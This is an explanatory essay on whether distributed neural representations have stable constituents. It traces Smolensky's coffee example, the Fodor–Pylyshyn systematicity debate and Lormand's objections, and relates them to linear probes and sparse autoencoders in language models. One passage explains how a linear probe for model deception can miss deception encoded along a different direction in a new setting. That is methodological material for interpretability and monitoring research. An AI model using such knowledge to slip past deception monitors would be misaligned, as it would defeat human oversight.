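# Context-dependence of distributed constituents: from Smolensky's coffee example to feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

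## Distributed representations and the dispute over constituents

A neural network represents things as patterns of numbers across many simple processing units. When the thing has parts, like a cup with coffee in it, one can ask whether the pattern has matching parts, and whether the part for coffee stays the same when the coffee is in a can. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Paul Smolensky (1988) argued that the pattern for coffee changes with its surroundings. Connectionism is the study of the mind using such networks, and in 1988 the question was about human thought. Researchers now ask it about language models, whose internal states they break into pieces with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. They often find several pieces where they expected one per concept.

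### Units, activation vectors and two kinds of code

Each unit in a network has an activation value, a single number computed from the values of the units that feed into it. Smolensky describes one unit's influence on another as the first unit's activation times the weight of the connection between them, so a positive weight raises the second unit's value and a negative weight lowers it. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. No one specifies what values the hidden units, which lie between input and output, should take, so researchers have to work out afterwards what those units represent.

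An activation vector is the list of numbers that a group of units holds at one moment. Three units might hold (0.9, 0, 0.4), which we can picture as a point in three-dimensional space or an arrow from the origin to that point. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps such a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* is a survey of research on how these models work internally. In it, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at a given layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

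*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes local representation, in which each entity has its own unit, as the most straightforward scheme. With three units that are either on (1) or off (0), cold milk could be (1, 0, 0), toast (0, 1, 0) and coffee (0, 0, 1), which leaves no unit for a fourth thing. In a distributed representation, the same units could instead stand for the properties *liquid*, *hot* and *brown*. Cold milk is still (1, 0, 0), but toast is now (0, 1, 1), coffee is (1, 1, 1), and tree bark is (0, 0, 1). The three units can now represent up to eight different things, and similar things get similar patterns.

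The distributed code can be ambiguous when it represents two items together. The natural way to represent a glass of milk beside a slice of toast is to switch on both patterns, but this gives (1, 1, 1), which is the pattern for coffee. The local code gives (1, 1, 0) for the same breakfast, from which we can tell that the items are milk and toast.

Course slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relation between two types of representation, such as concepts and neurons. Each concept involves many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. By this definition, whether a code is distributed depends on which items it is taken to represent. The code above is distributed with respect to foods but local with respect to fine-grained properties like heat, which connectionists call microfeatures.

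### What a constituent is

A constituent is a part of a complex representation that stands for a part of what the whole represents. The word "Mary" is a constituent of the sentence "John loves Mary". In a computer, a café's order record might have one field for the drink and one for the container. The drink field holds the characters "coffee" whether the container field holds "cup" or "can". The symbol is reusable because a program can copy those characters, compare them with another order, or put them into a new expression, regardless of which record they came from.

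The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made constituent structure central to their attack on connectionism. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), they say that a representation has constituent structure only when "the parts of semantically evaluable entities are themselves semantically evaluable", meaning that the parts must have meanings too. They compare two machines that infer A from A&B. The first writes P whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on its tape. This rule works because the expression "A&B" literally contains the expression "A". The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The label "A&B" has parts but the node does not, and the network would run in exactly the same way with any other labels.

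Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue that spreading each node over many units does not help. If none of the units in a pattern means anything by itself, the pattern is as atomic as a single node. Microfeatures do mean something by themselves, but Fodor and Pylyshyn still do not count them as constituents. *Has-a-handle* may help to define the concept CUP, but it is not a part of CUP in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". By the same standard, the *brown* unit in the breakfast example is not a constituent of the coffee representation.

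### Systematicity and the dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument that a mind needs constituents is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Any English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might be able to say only one of these, since one can memorise any entry without the rest. The connection between the two thoughts is expected if they consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but it would be an accident if each were an unstructured node.

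Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the point to a language with four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles this language perfectly and is probably the most efficient way to do so. But the table does not explain why every speaker should have all four sentences rather than only three.

The parts that expressions share must also keep their meaning. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean is little help in understanding the idiom "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore require a word to make approximately the same contribution to every expression in which it occurs. They use this requirement to argue against Smolensky, who had proposed that the versions of a concept share a family resemblance rather than being strictly identical. For example, if turtles are slower than rabbits and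 rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. It is hard to see why this conclusion should follow if "slower than" has merely similar meanings in the two premises.

This requirement concerns meaning, which can stay the same while the physical pattern varies. In a footnote on how symbol structures map onto brain states, Fodor and Pylyshyn allow physical properties to vary as long as they are functionally equivalent. The same presumably holds for constituents. If so, a vector for coffee that varies across contexts would be a problem only if some later process treated its versions differently, for example by responding to one but not another.

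Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument leaves the connectionist with a dilemma. A network whose representations lack constituents does not explain systematicity, because it can be wired to have only one of the two thoughts about John and the girl as easily as both. A network that has constituents, and processes that operate on them, is a classical symbol system running on units, much as an ordinary computer runs on transistors. Fodor and Pylyshyn do not object to networks of this second sort, but they deny that such networks amount to a new theory of thought. Their closing list of options also includes combining structured representations with purely associative processes, which they expect to fail, and limiting connectionism to the parts of cognition that consist of statistical inference, which they expect to be small.

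The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa disputed the classical premise that compositional representations entail systematic ones. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that he reached this conclusion by considering a Turing machine that computes over symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that one can contrive a symbol system with gaps, for instance by a grammar that allows only *a* in first position and only *b* or *c* elsewhere. They reply that such a grammar is more complicated than the unrestricted one, so systematicity is the default with symbols but requires something extra in networks. This makes the classical argument a comparison of defaults rather than a proof, which is a fair reading of the original claim that a classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to accommodate a gap.

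Smolensky accepted that networks need a special mechanism to represent constituent structure. He proposed the tensor product, which binds each content to a role by multiplication, so that one can recover a constituent from the whole even though the constituent is not physically present in it.

Language models today can handle John and the girl in either order, but this does not settle the dispute, because the 1988 argument was about representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, point out that most tests measure only behaviour. One popular benchmark has a network translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions, and critics have argued that a model can score well on it using simple modelling tricks, without any structured representation. If a model passes a test that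 does demand systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues note that only an examination of the model's internals can confirm this, and that a model which behaved systematically without such representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge altogether.

### Concepts as directions

Those who examine the internals mostly start from the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed vector in activation space. In the form that Barez and colleagues give, an activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum,

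h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction for one concept and each α is the strength with which that concept is present. To measure a concept, one projects h onto its direction (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). To strengthen the concept, one adds more of its direction to h. The hypothesis has become very popular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also separate a strong version, on which all features take this form, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version looks false: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example. The weak version is hard to refute, since failure for one concept leaves all the others open.

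A space with d dimensions can hold at most d directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent far more than d features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are a crude example. When one feature is active with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values correctly identifies the active feature. When all three are active with strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero and no feature can be recovered. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions with much less interference than in this example.

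The usual evidence for superposition is that sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that so many feature directions, in a space with far fewer dimensions, must lie nearly at right angles. The count alone does not establish this, because although the directions cannot all be at right angles, many of them could be close together. The count also overstates the number of concepts if a single concept can correspond to several features. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, which they still treat as a hypothesis.

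A direction that recurs wherever its concept does would be a good candidate for a constituent. Yet simply adding such directions together brings back a problem that Fodor and Pylyshyn raised in 1988. The vectors for John, loving and the girl have the same sum whoever does the loving. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that the number sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 are likewise indistinguishable if each is represented as a sum of three concepts. One could give every pairing of content and position its own direction, but the number of pairings grows quickly and the sum no longer records that they are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same complaint about feature sets with entries like "John-subject" and "Mary-object". Nothing in such a set connects "Mary-object" with "Mary-subject", so it doesn't explain why anyone who has one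 should also have the other.

### What depends on a stable encoding

The stability of a constituent matters in practice to people who read networks to monitor or control them. Suppose a researcher wants to detect deception in a language model. She trains a linear probe, a classifier that measures activation vectors along one direction, on examples from business negotiations. In these examples, deception contributes a vector of length 1 along that direction, and she sets an alarm to go off at 0.7. If the model encodes deception in another setting with a vector of the same length at 60 degrees to the first, the probe reads 0.5 and the alarm doesn't go off, so the researcher can't tell the deception from honesty by the reading.

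Interventions have the same problem. If she adds the old direction to the model's activations in the new setting, only half of the added vector's length lies along the direction the model uses there. A larger component (about 0.87) is perpendicular to that direction and affects whatever else that part of the space encodes. Barez and colleagues list among the field's limits that an intervention on an identified mechanism may work in one setting and fail in another.

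This kind of failure can occur even if the model's encoding has not changed. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from limited data may also capture factors that co-occur with the target. For example, if all the examples of deception were also about money, the probe may have learned a mixture of the two, and more varied examples would fix this. But if the model uses quite different directions in different settings, more examples will not produce a single good one.

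The researcher may also have picked the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player about to move, were right 99 per cent of the time, while probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. A researcher who had tried only the black and white probes might have concluded that the network had no stable encoding of the board. A black stone is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so the network's encoding of *black* depended on context, while its encoding of *mine* did not.

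## Smolensky's coffee example step by step

The coffee example is a thought experiment about a short list of features. It began at the 1984 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, where Pylyshyn, a critic of connectionism, proposed a way to find the constituent for coffee in a distributed representation. He suggested starting with the representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting the representation of a cup without coffee. The remainder would be the representation of coffee.

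The procedure works on symbols. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, writes the full cup as with(cup, coffee) and the empty one as with(cup, NULL). The difference is the symbol *coffee*, and starting from with(can, coffee) gives the same symbol. Smolensky subtracted patterns of activity instead and found that the result depends on the container.

Smolensky also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about constituents applies only to networks whose representations are all local. A distributed pattern, he said, has constituents at two levels. The lower, subconceptual level consists of the activities of single units. The higher, conceptual level consists of groups of these activities that stand for familiar things like coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint that *has-a-handle* is no part of the concept CUP concerns the lower level, while the coffee example is about the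 higher one.

### Subtracting the cup

Smolensky imagines a crude code of microfeatures and names six units that would be active for a cup with coffee. He concedes that a proper model would use finer features, but considers these low-level enough to make the point. If active units have the value 1 and inactive units 0, the subtraction is as follows:

| Unit | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
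|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom surface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid contacting porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The units for the container cancel, leaving five. Smolensky accepts that these represent coffee in some sense, but only "coffee in the context of cup". Two of them would be strange in a general concept of coffee, because the liquid's curved sides and bottom come from the cup, and coffee touches porcelain only when it is in a porcelain container.

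The subtraction is tidy partly because the one unit for the cup itself has the same value in both columns and cancels out. But an empty cup might also activate a unit for *air contacting porcelain*, which would switch off when coffee filled the cup. The difference vector would then contain a −1 for that unit, and the supposed representation of coffee would include the absence of air from a cup.

### Can, tree and man

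Smolensky also suggests starting with a can, a tree or a man with coffee instead of a cup, and subtracting the same thing without coffee. The 1988 article does not list the features for these cases, but Lormand reports what remains in a fuller version of the example from 1989. Subtraction leaves burnt-smelling granules stacked in a cylindrical shape in the can case, and brown beans hanging in mid-air in the tree case. In the man case it leaves a cup with coffee, because the man without coffee has no cup either.

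To compare the results, we need a few more units. One stands for the stacked granules and another for the hanging beans. Three others stand for the can's metal cylinder, the tree's trunk and the man's body, and these cancel just as the cup did. The coffee vectors below include only the eight units active in at least one difference.

| Unit | Cup | Can | Tree | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
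| Brown liquid with flat top surface | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom surface | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid contacting porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Granules stacked in a cylinder | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown beans hanging in mid-air | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is a common measure of their similarity. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of ones and zeros, it equals the number of active units they share divided by the square root of the product of their numbers of active units. The cup vector has five active units and the can vector has two, and they share one, so their cosine is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The can and man vectors have a cosine of about 0.29. The tree vector has a cosine of 0 with all the others.

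The cup and man vectors, by contrast, have five and six active units and share five of them, which gives a cosine of about 0.91. On these features, the pattern for coffee in the context of a cup is "quite different" only from the patterns for can and tree, although Smolensky says the same of the pattern for man. Adding plausible units, such as fingers around a handle or a raised forearm, could make the man pattern less similar, but someone would have to choose to include them.

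### An approximate decomposition

The first of Smolensky's two conclusions is about the whole pattern. The symbolic expression for a cup with coffee has exactly three constituents, *coffee*, *cup* and *with*. We can identify one part of the pattern of activity with coffee and another with the cup, but the boundary between them is vague. Some features, such as Smolensky's example *brown liquid contacting porcelain*, belong only to the interaction of the two.

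The subtraction above assigned that feature to the coffee only because we took away the cup. We could instead take away the coffee. Coffee spilled on a table might activate the units for a flat top surface, hot liquid and burnt odour. Subtracting this pattern from the one for the cup with coffee leaves three units to represent the cup: the container with a handle, the curved sides and bottom, and the contact with porcelain. The two subtractions give five units for coffee and three for the cup, although the whole pattern had only six, because the curved sides and the contact with porcelain are counted in both. A rule about which part to subtract first would not make these two units properly belong to either.

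### A constituent that varies

Smolensky's second conclusion is that the coffee pattern is "a context-dependent constituent" wherever we draw its boundary. He means that the structure it belongs to heavily influences its internal structure.

The decomposition can be exact even when the coffee pattern depends on context. For example, a network could have one block of units for contents and another for containers, with the pattern in the contents block changing with the container. Every unit belongs to one block or the other, so the decomposition is exact, but the coffee pattern is context-dependent. The decomposition can also be approximate without any context-dependence. Suppose a network has a unit for *liquid contacting its container*, whatever the container is made of. That unit belongs to the interaction of coffee and cup, so the decomposition is approximate. If the rest of the coffee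 pattern is constant, though, subtraction will give the same coffee vector for a cup, a jug or a flask.

The coffee vectors differ, but Smolensky holds that they all represent coffee because they bear a family resemblance to one another, the idea to which Fodor and Pylyshyn objected. In the 1989 passage that Lormand quotes, Smolensky says that what connects the patterns is "nothing other than a type of family resemblance". The phrase comes from Wittgenstein, who observed that the members of a family may resemble one another through overlapping traits, with no trait that all of them have.

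In the table, the cup, can and man vectors share burnt odour, but the tree vector shares no features with them, so we have no reason to count it as part of the family. Adding a unit for *brown*, which is active in all four vectors, makes every pair overlap. The cosine between cup and can rises from 0.32 to 0.47, and the cosine between can and tree rises from 0 to 0.41. The similarity between the vectors therefore depends heavily on which features we include.

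According to Smolensky, what the coffee vectors have in common is directly responsible for their common effects on later processing. For example, a later unit with a positive connection only from burnt odour will respond to coffee in a cup, in a can and in a man's hand, even though the coffee pattern is not exactly the same in the three cases. Another unit, with a positive connection from hot liquid, will respond to the coffee in the cup but not to the granules in the can, which would make it useful as a warning about scalding. Context-dependence can be useful in this way because some things are true of coffee in a cup but not of coffee in general.

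Smolensky concludes that approximate equivalence between coffee vectors plays a role quite close to that of exact identity in a symbolic system. How close depends on the inference. A process that should treat all coffee alike, say because it all contains caffeine, needs something that every coffee vector has and other vectors lack. Every coffee vector has the unit for *brown*, but so does the vector for tree bark. The process could instead learn to respond to brown liquid, granules and beans separately, but then the vectors' resemblance would not explain why it treats them alike. Lormand objects on similar grounds that the system would need a further symbol to classify all these things as the same stuff.

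### Context around a symbol and context inside it

According to Smolensky, a symbol's context in a classical symbolic system consists of the other symbols around it, whereas in the connectionist systems he describes, the context is inside the symbol and consists of subsymbols, his name for the activities of individual units.

We can see the difference by removing a constituent from its surroundings. The characters "coffee" are the same in every record, so we can't tell from them which record they were copied from. The coffee vector taken from the cup still has an active unit for contact with porcelain, so we can tell what kind of container the coffee was in. We could look for context-dependence in a real network the same way, by isolating the vector for a concept and checking whether it still carries information about where the concept occurred. A positive result would be weaker evidence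 than it appears unless we know that the subtraction removed everything that belonged to the container alone.

Smolensky used the coffee example in two further papers, from 1987 and 1988, to which Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. In that exchange, the example's structure is called weak compositional structure. The whole pattern consists of parts, but only approximately, and the parts vary from one whole to another. Smolensky claimed strong compositional structure for his tensor products, in which a constituent's vector does not vary with its neighbours. Lormand reports that Smolensky insisted weak structure is not the same as joining fixed representations of coffee and cup. For this reason, Smolensky thought a network with weak structure would not simply be a classical system implemented in units.

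### The shared part and the context part

Smolensky gives no formula for any of this. The one below is not his. It adapts the method by which statisticians analyse tables with two factors, such as crop yields by fertiliser and soil. Let v(x,c) be the activation vector for content x in context c, and write it as a sum of four vectors:

v(x,c) = a + f(x) + g(c) + h(x,c)

Here a is a constant, f(x) is what the content contributes in every context, and g(c) is what the context contributes whatever the content. The interaction term, h(x,c), is what the particular combination of content and context adds beyond the other three terms.

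We can always write v in this way, and in more ways than one. For example, we could add some vector to f(coffee) and subtract the same vector from h(coffee,c) in every context, and no total would change. Two conventions remove this freedom. The first is that an absent content, written ∅, contributes nothing, so that f(∅) and h(∅,c) are both zero. The second is that h(coffee,c) averages to zero over the contexts under study. Pylyshyn's subtraction then gives

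v(coffee,c) − v(∅,c) = [a + f(coffee) + g(c) + h(coffee,c)] − [a + g(c)] = f(coffee) + h(coffee,c)

The constant and the context's own contribution cancel, leaving a shared part, f(coffee), which is the same in every context, and a context part, h(coffee,c), which varies. We find the shared part by averaging the coffee vectors over all the contexts, and then subtract that average from the cup's coffee vector to get the context part for the cup.

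The context part h is zero in every context exactly when the subtraction always gives the same vector. If h is zero, each difference is f(coffee). Conversely, if all the differences are equal, h is the same vector in every context, and since it averages to zero, it must be zero. In that case, adding the same vector to the representation of any empty container gives the representation of that container with coffee, and we could call this vector *the* representation of coffee without qualification.

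There is also a test that doesn't depend on the conventions. Subtract the can's coffee vector from the cup's:

[v(coffee,cup) − v(∅,cup)] − [v(coffee,can) − v(∅,can)] = h(coffee,cup) − h(coffee,can)

If the result is zero, the step from the empty cup to the full cup is the same as the step from the empty can to the full can, and the four activation vectors form a parallelogram. With the microfeatures above, the result is far from zero. It has a 1 for each of the four liquid units and a −1 for the granules.

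To measure how much the coffee vectors share, we can average the four columns of the second table. This gives 0.75 for burnt odour, 0.5 for each of the four liquid units, and 0.25 for the handle, the granules and the beans. The squared length of this average is 1.75. The squared lengths of the four coffee vectors are 5, 2, 1 and 6, with a mean of 3.5. So the shared part accounts for half of the mean squared length, and the context parts account for the other half.

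The shared part accounts for half of the coffee vectors' mean squared length, although no unit is active in all four. That figure should be compared with 25 per cent rather than zero, because the average of four vectors at right angles to one another still accounts for a quarter of their mean squared length, even though they have nothing in common. The figure also depends on the choice of contexts. Without the man, whose coffee vector nearly duplicates the cup's, the shared part falls to about 42 per cent, and the figure for vectors at right angles rises to 33 per cent.

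A concept can have a nonzero context part without changing direction. Suppose that coffee contributes (2, 0) in one context and (1, 0) in another. The shared part is (1.5, 0), and the context parts are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Both coffee vectors point in the same direction, so a linear probe along that direction would detect both, with a reading twice as high for the first. Someone who wants to detect coffee with a direction should therefore look at the angles between the coffee vectors as well as the size of the context parts.

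### How much depends on the list of features

The example shows that a code is possible in which a complex pattern has a recognisable part for coffee, yet no single vector is that part in every context. A representation can therefore have parts that are not fixed and reusable, at least if the five active units in the first table represent coffee. The example also shows that Pylyshyn's procedure is incomplete as a definition, because "the" representation of coffee exists only if the interaction is zero, and the procedure gives no reason to expect that.

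The example provides no evidence about which codes networks use. Smolensky wrote the features himself and did not train a network to see whether it would learn units like them. He included features that describe both the coffee and its container, so the representation of coffee was bound to include some of its context.

The example also changes the state of the coffee, not only its container. The coffee is a hot drink in the cup, a dry powder in the can and a crop on the tree, and a code that represented these identically would leave out important facts about them. A cleaner comparison puts hot coffee in both the cup and the can. The can's active units are then those for a flat top, curved sides, hot liquid and burnt odour, plus a new one for *brown liquid contacting metal*. Four of these five are also active for the cup, so the cosine rises from 0.32 to 0.8. Most of the original difference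 between cup and can therefore came from the state of the coffee, and the container changed only the unit for contact with porcelain or metal.

We can remove that last difference by replacing the units for the liquid's shape and for what it touches with three simpler ones, *brown liquid*, *porcelain* and *metal*. The porcelain then belongs to the cup and cancels in the subtraction, as the metal does for the can. Coffee becomes *brown liquid*, *hot liquid* and *burnt odour* in both containers, so h is zero.

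This simpler code, however, cannot distinguish a cup with coffee in it from an empty cup standing in a puddle of hot coffee. Both activate exactly the same units, much as milk beside toast produced the pattern for coffee in the breakfast example. The two scenes differ in the features that Smolensky assigned to the interaction. A network whose task depends on whether the coffee is in the cup must therefore encode the arrangement, for example with units for particular combinations or with tensor products.

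## Whether the coffee vectors are really context-dependent

Smolensky assumes that the vectors left after subtracting the cup, the can and the tree all represent coffee, and so concludes that coffee is a context-dependent constituent. Lormand denies that they all represent coffee. He argues that the example contains no context-dependence and only appears to because Smolensky assigned the wrong meanings to his patterns.

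### What the five units mean

Smolensky gives each unit a meaning of its own, such as *hot liquid* or *burnt odour*. Lormand sees no reason why a group of active units should mean anything more than its members' meanings joined by "and". On his reading, the coffee vector from the cup means roughly:

hot liquid(x) & burnt odour(x) & touches porcelain(x) & has curved sides and bottom(x)

The coffee vector from the cup means the same thing wherever it occurs. The vector from the can has a different meaning, burnt-smelling granules in the shape of a cylinder, but that meaning is fixed too. Both vectors are ordinary complex symbols with fixed parts, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists would need.

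To decide between the two readings, Lormand looks at what activates the pattern. A pattern that meant *cup with coffee* should, at least ideally, respond to a cup of dried coffee or a cup of coffee beans. Smolensky's pattern doesn't, since it consists of units for a hot brown liquid. Lormand adds that it may also respond to fake coffee if it is hot and brown and smells right. We would expect these responses from a pattern that meant *hot brown liquid*.

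By repeating x, the formula makes all four conditions about the same thing, which the units do not do. Active units for hot liquid and burnt odour indicate only that both are present, and the odour might come from some toast nearby. Lormand therefore reads slightly too much structure into the pattern. His objection doesn't need the extra structure, though, because "there is a hot liquid and there is a burnt odour" is just as independent of context.

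Smolensky could propose a looser standard of meaning. In a café that serves only hot coffee in porcelain cups, the pattern does everything a representation of coffee has to do. This standard fits his own view that an internal state represents the environment correctly to the extent that the system meets its goals, such as predicting what will happen next. Lormand replies that a looser standard would erase the contrast with symbols, because the English phrase "hot brown liquid" and its counterpart in a language of thought would then also count as representations of coffee that work only in some contexts.

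Smolensky's account doesn't settle what the five units mean. He says that when a system fails to meet its goals, one generally cannot trace the failure to a particular component of its state. His test of meaning therefore applies to whole states, whereas the dispute is about a part of one. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of a book by the philosopher Andy Clark, Stich (1994) objects more broadly that connectionists keep making claims about representation without saying what they mean by the word or mentioning the large philosophical literature on it.

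Lormand's reading seems the better one for the example as Smolensky describes it, because it fits what the units respond to. On this reading, the network has stable constituents, but none of them represents coffee, which is a drawback for anyone who hoped to find such a representation.

### What would mark them as the same stuff

Lormand accepts this consequence and bases a second objection on it. A system could have patterns for the hot liquid, the granules and the hanging beans without representing any of them as coffee. To represent them as coffee, it must at least treat them as the same kind of stuff. Lormand says Smolensky's appeal to family resemblance doesn't explain how it could, because Smolensky identifies no resemblance that would make a causal difference. The system seems to need another symbol to classify all three together, and that symbol might well be a context-independent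 representation of coffee.

In a note, Lormand considers how a system might manage without such a symbol. Two patterns could count as representing the same stuff if a chain of sufficiently similar patterns connected them. We can add two units to the coffee example, *brown* and *small solid pieces*, and require neighbouring patterns in the chain to share at least two active units. Coffee in the cup and coffee in the can share *burnt odour* and *brown*. Coffee in the can and coffee on the tree share *brown* and *small solid pieces*. Coffee in the cup and coffee on the tree share only *brown*, but they are connected through coffee in the can.

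Lormand doubts that one could keep tea and cocoa beans out of such chains, and he is right about tea. A porcelain cup of hot black tea activates every unit that the cup of coffee does except burnt odour, so the two share five active units. Any threshold low enough to link the coffee in the cup to the coffee in the can will also link the coffee in the cup to the tea.

The shared part, f(coffee), could be a useful version of the marker Lormand asks for only if it separated coffee from other things. He allows that a part common to all the patterns could be the marker, even if its only function were to label them as the same stuff. But we found f(coffee) by averaging, and any set of vectors has an average, whether or not they have anything in common.

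We can check this by projecting each of the original eight-unit vectors onto the average. Coffee gives 2.75 in the cup, 1 in the can, 0.25 on the tree and 3 with the man. The cup of tea, which activates the four liquid units, gives 2. A detector that used the average therefore could not accept the coffee in the can or on the tree without also accepting the tea.

Adding the values of just two units, *burnt odour* and *brown beans hanging in mid-air*, gives a better direction. The sum is 1 for all four coffee vectors and 0 for tea. A later unit with equal positive connections from these two would respond equally to coffee in every context, although no single unit is active in all four vectors. It would also respond to burnt toast, so it is still a poor coffee detector, but it shows that the patterns in one layer can vary with context while a unit in the next layer responds to all of them in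 the same way.

That later unit would be another symbol of the kind Lormand has in mind. It wouldn't support the appeal to family resemblance, because a burnt smell and a hanging bean are not similar. They go together only because training, or a programmer, connected both to the same unit.

Smolensky replies that constituents can explain a network's behaviour without being exactly the same each time. In a commentary published with his 1988 article, Antony and Levine argued that symbolic constituents either play a real part in explaining what a network does, in which case the network implements a symbol system, or play none, in which case connectionism eliminates them. Smolensky responded that they had ignored what he said about the common effects of the coffee vectors, and that there is a third possibility, in which constituents could give approximate explanations of what a network does.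 Newtonian mechanics similarly explains the motion of everyday objects even though, according to quantum theory, its laws are only approximately true.

The analogy with Newtonian physics shows that Smolensky's position is coherent, but it would be more informative if we knew where the approximation holds. Physicists can say when Newton's laws are accurate enough, roughly for heavy and slow-moving bodies. Smolensky lists some conditions under which a network should resemble a symbol system, such as having a very large number of units, but we can't use them to decide which coffee vectors are similar enough for which purposes.

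Another commentator, the psychologist Denise Dellarosa, thought that context-dependence made connectionist models more realistic. People who recall a fact often also recall, without trying to, when they learned it or who told them. In her view, human knowledge mixes fact and context so thoroughly that context-free knowledge is hard to find. But someone who remembers both a fact and when she learned it might have a stable representation of the fact with a memory attached. She would recall the same things if the representation itself varied with context, so her recollections are not evidence against a marker.

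### Whether the meaning of a part can depend on the whole

Even if the coffee vectors vary in the way Smolensky says, a network that uses them may still have a language of thought. Lormand points out that many traditional symbol systems use context-independent symbols, so context-dependence would distinguish Smolensky's network from those systems. It would distinguish the network from every language of thought only if the constituents of a language of thought must be context-independent, and Smolensky gives no argument for this.

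Lormand supplies one himself. The meaning of a complex symbol is supposed to depend on the meanings of its parts. Suppose that a symbol *a* means one thing in the complex symbol *Fa* and another in *Ga*. We must then look at the whole to find out what *a* means, so the meaning of *a* depends on the meaning of *Fa*, rather than the reverse. If some other property of *a* stays constant and determines, together with the context, what *a* means, then the meaning of the whole would depend on that property and not on the meaning of *a*.

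An old tension lies behind this argument. The Gradient's *How to Stop Worrying About Compositionality* describes two principles commonly attributed, perhaps wrongly, to the logician Gottlob Frege. The first is that the meaning of a sentence is a function of the meanings of its parts, and the second is that words have meaning only as parts of sentences.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the constant property might itself be a kind of meaning. The word "I" refers to different people on different occasions, but always to the speaker. Many philosophers would count this rule as part of what "I" means, and the rule is the same in every sentence. Lormand himself calls context-independence only an initially plausible requirement.

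He also notices that the argument may not apply to coffee. In one kind of context-dependence, a single symbol has several meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Compositionality* gives the example of "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam", where the rest of the sentence leads people to think of a machine rather than a bird. Smolensky describes the other kind, in which a single meaning has several symbols, as if a café wrote "coffee" on orders for cups and "Kaffee" on orders for cans. The word varies with the container, but each word means coffee by itself, so the meaning of the order still depends on the meanings of its parts.

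According to Lormand, the exception is a pattern that doesn't mean coffee when taken alone. He thinks Smolensky's patterns do, and asks what else they could represent, but he has just argued that one of them represents a hot brown liquid. The vector from the tree is a single active unit for brown beans hanging in mid-air, which could equally be carob. If it means coffee only when the rest of the pattern represents a coffee tree, its meaning does depend on the whole and the argument applies after all.

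### Fodor and McLaughlin's dilemma

Fodor and McLaughlin ask what context-dependent parts could explain. They present Smolensky with Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma: his networks either fail to explain systematicity or merely implement a classical system.

In the coffee example, the outcome depends on what later processes respond to. A later unit that responds only to burnt odour responds to a fixed part, as a classical process would. If later processes instead learn to respond to each coffee vector separately, the network's ability to handle coffee in a cup gives us no reason to expect it to handle coffee in a can.

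The formula from the last section makes the difficulty more exact. Suppose a network has representations of coffee in a cup, tea in a cup and tea in a can. If the interaction term h is always zero, these three determine the fourth:

v(coffee,can) = v(coffee,cup) − v(tea,cup) + v(tea,can)

If h is not zero, the same sum generally gives the wrong vector, and the network must get the right one some other way. So the network cannot build the context part of a representation by recombining what it already has.

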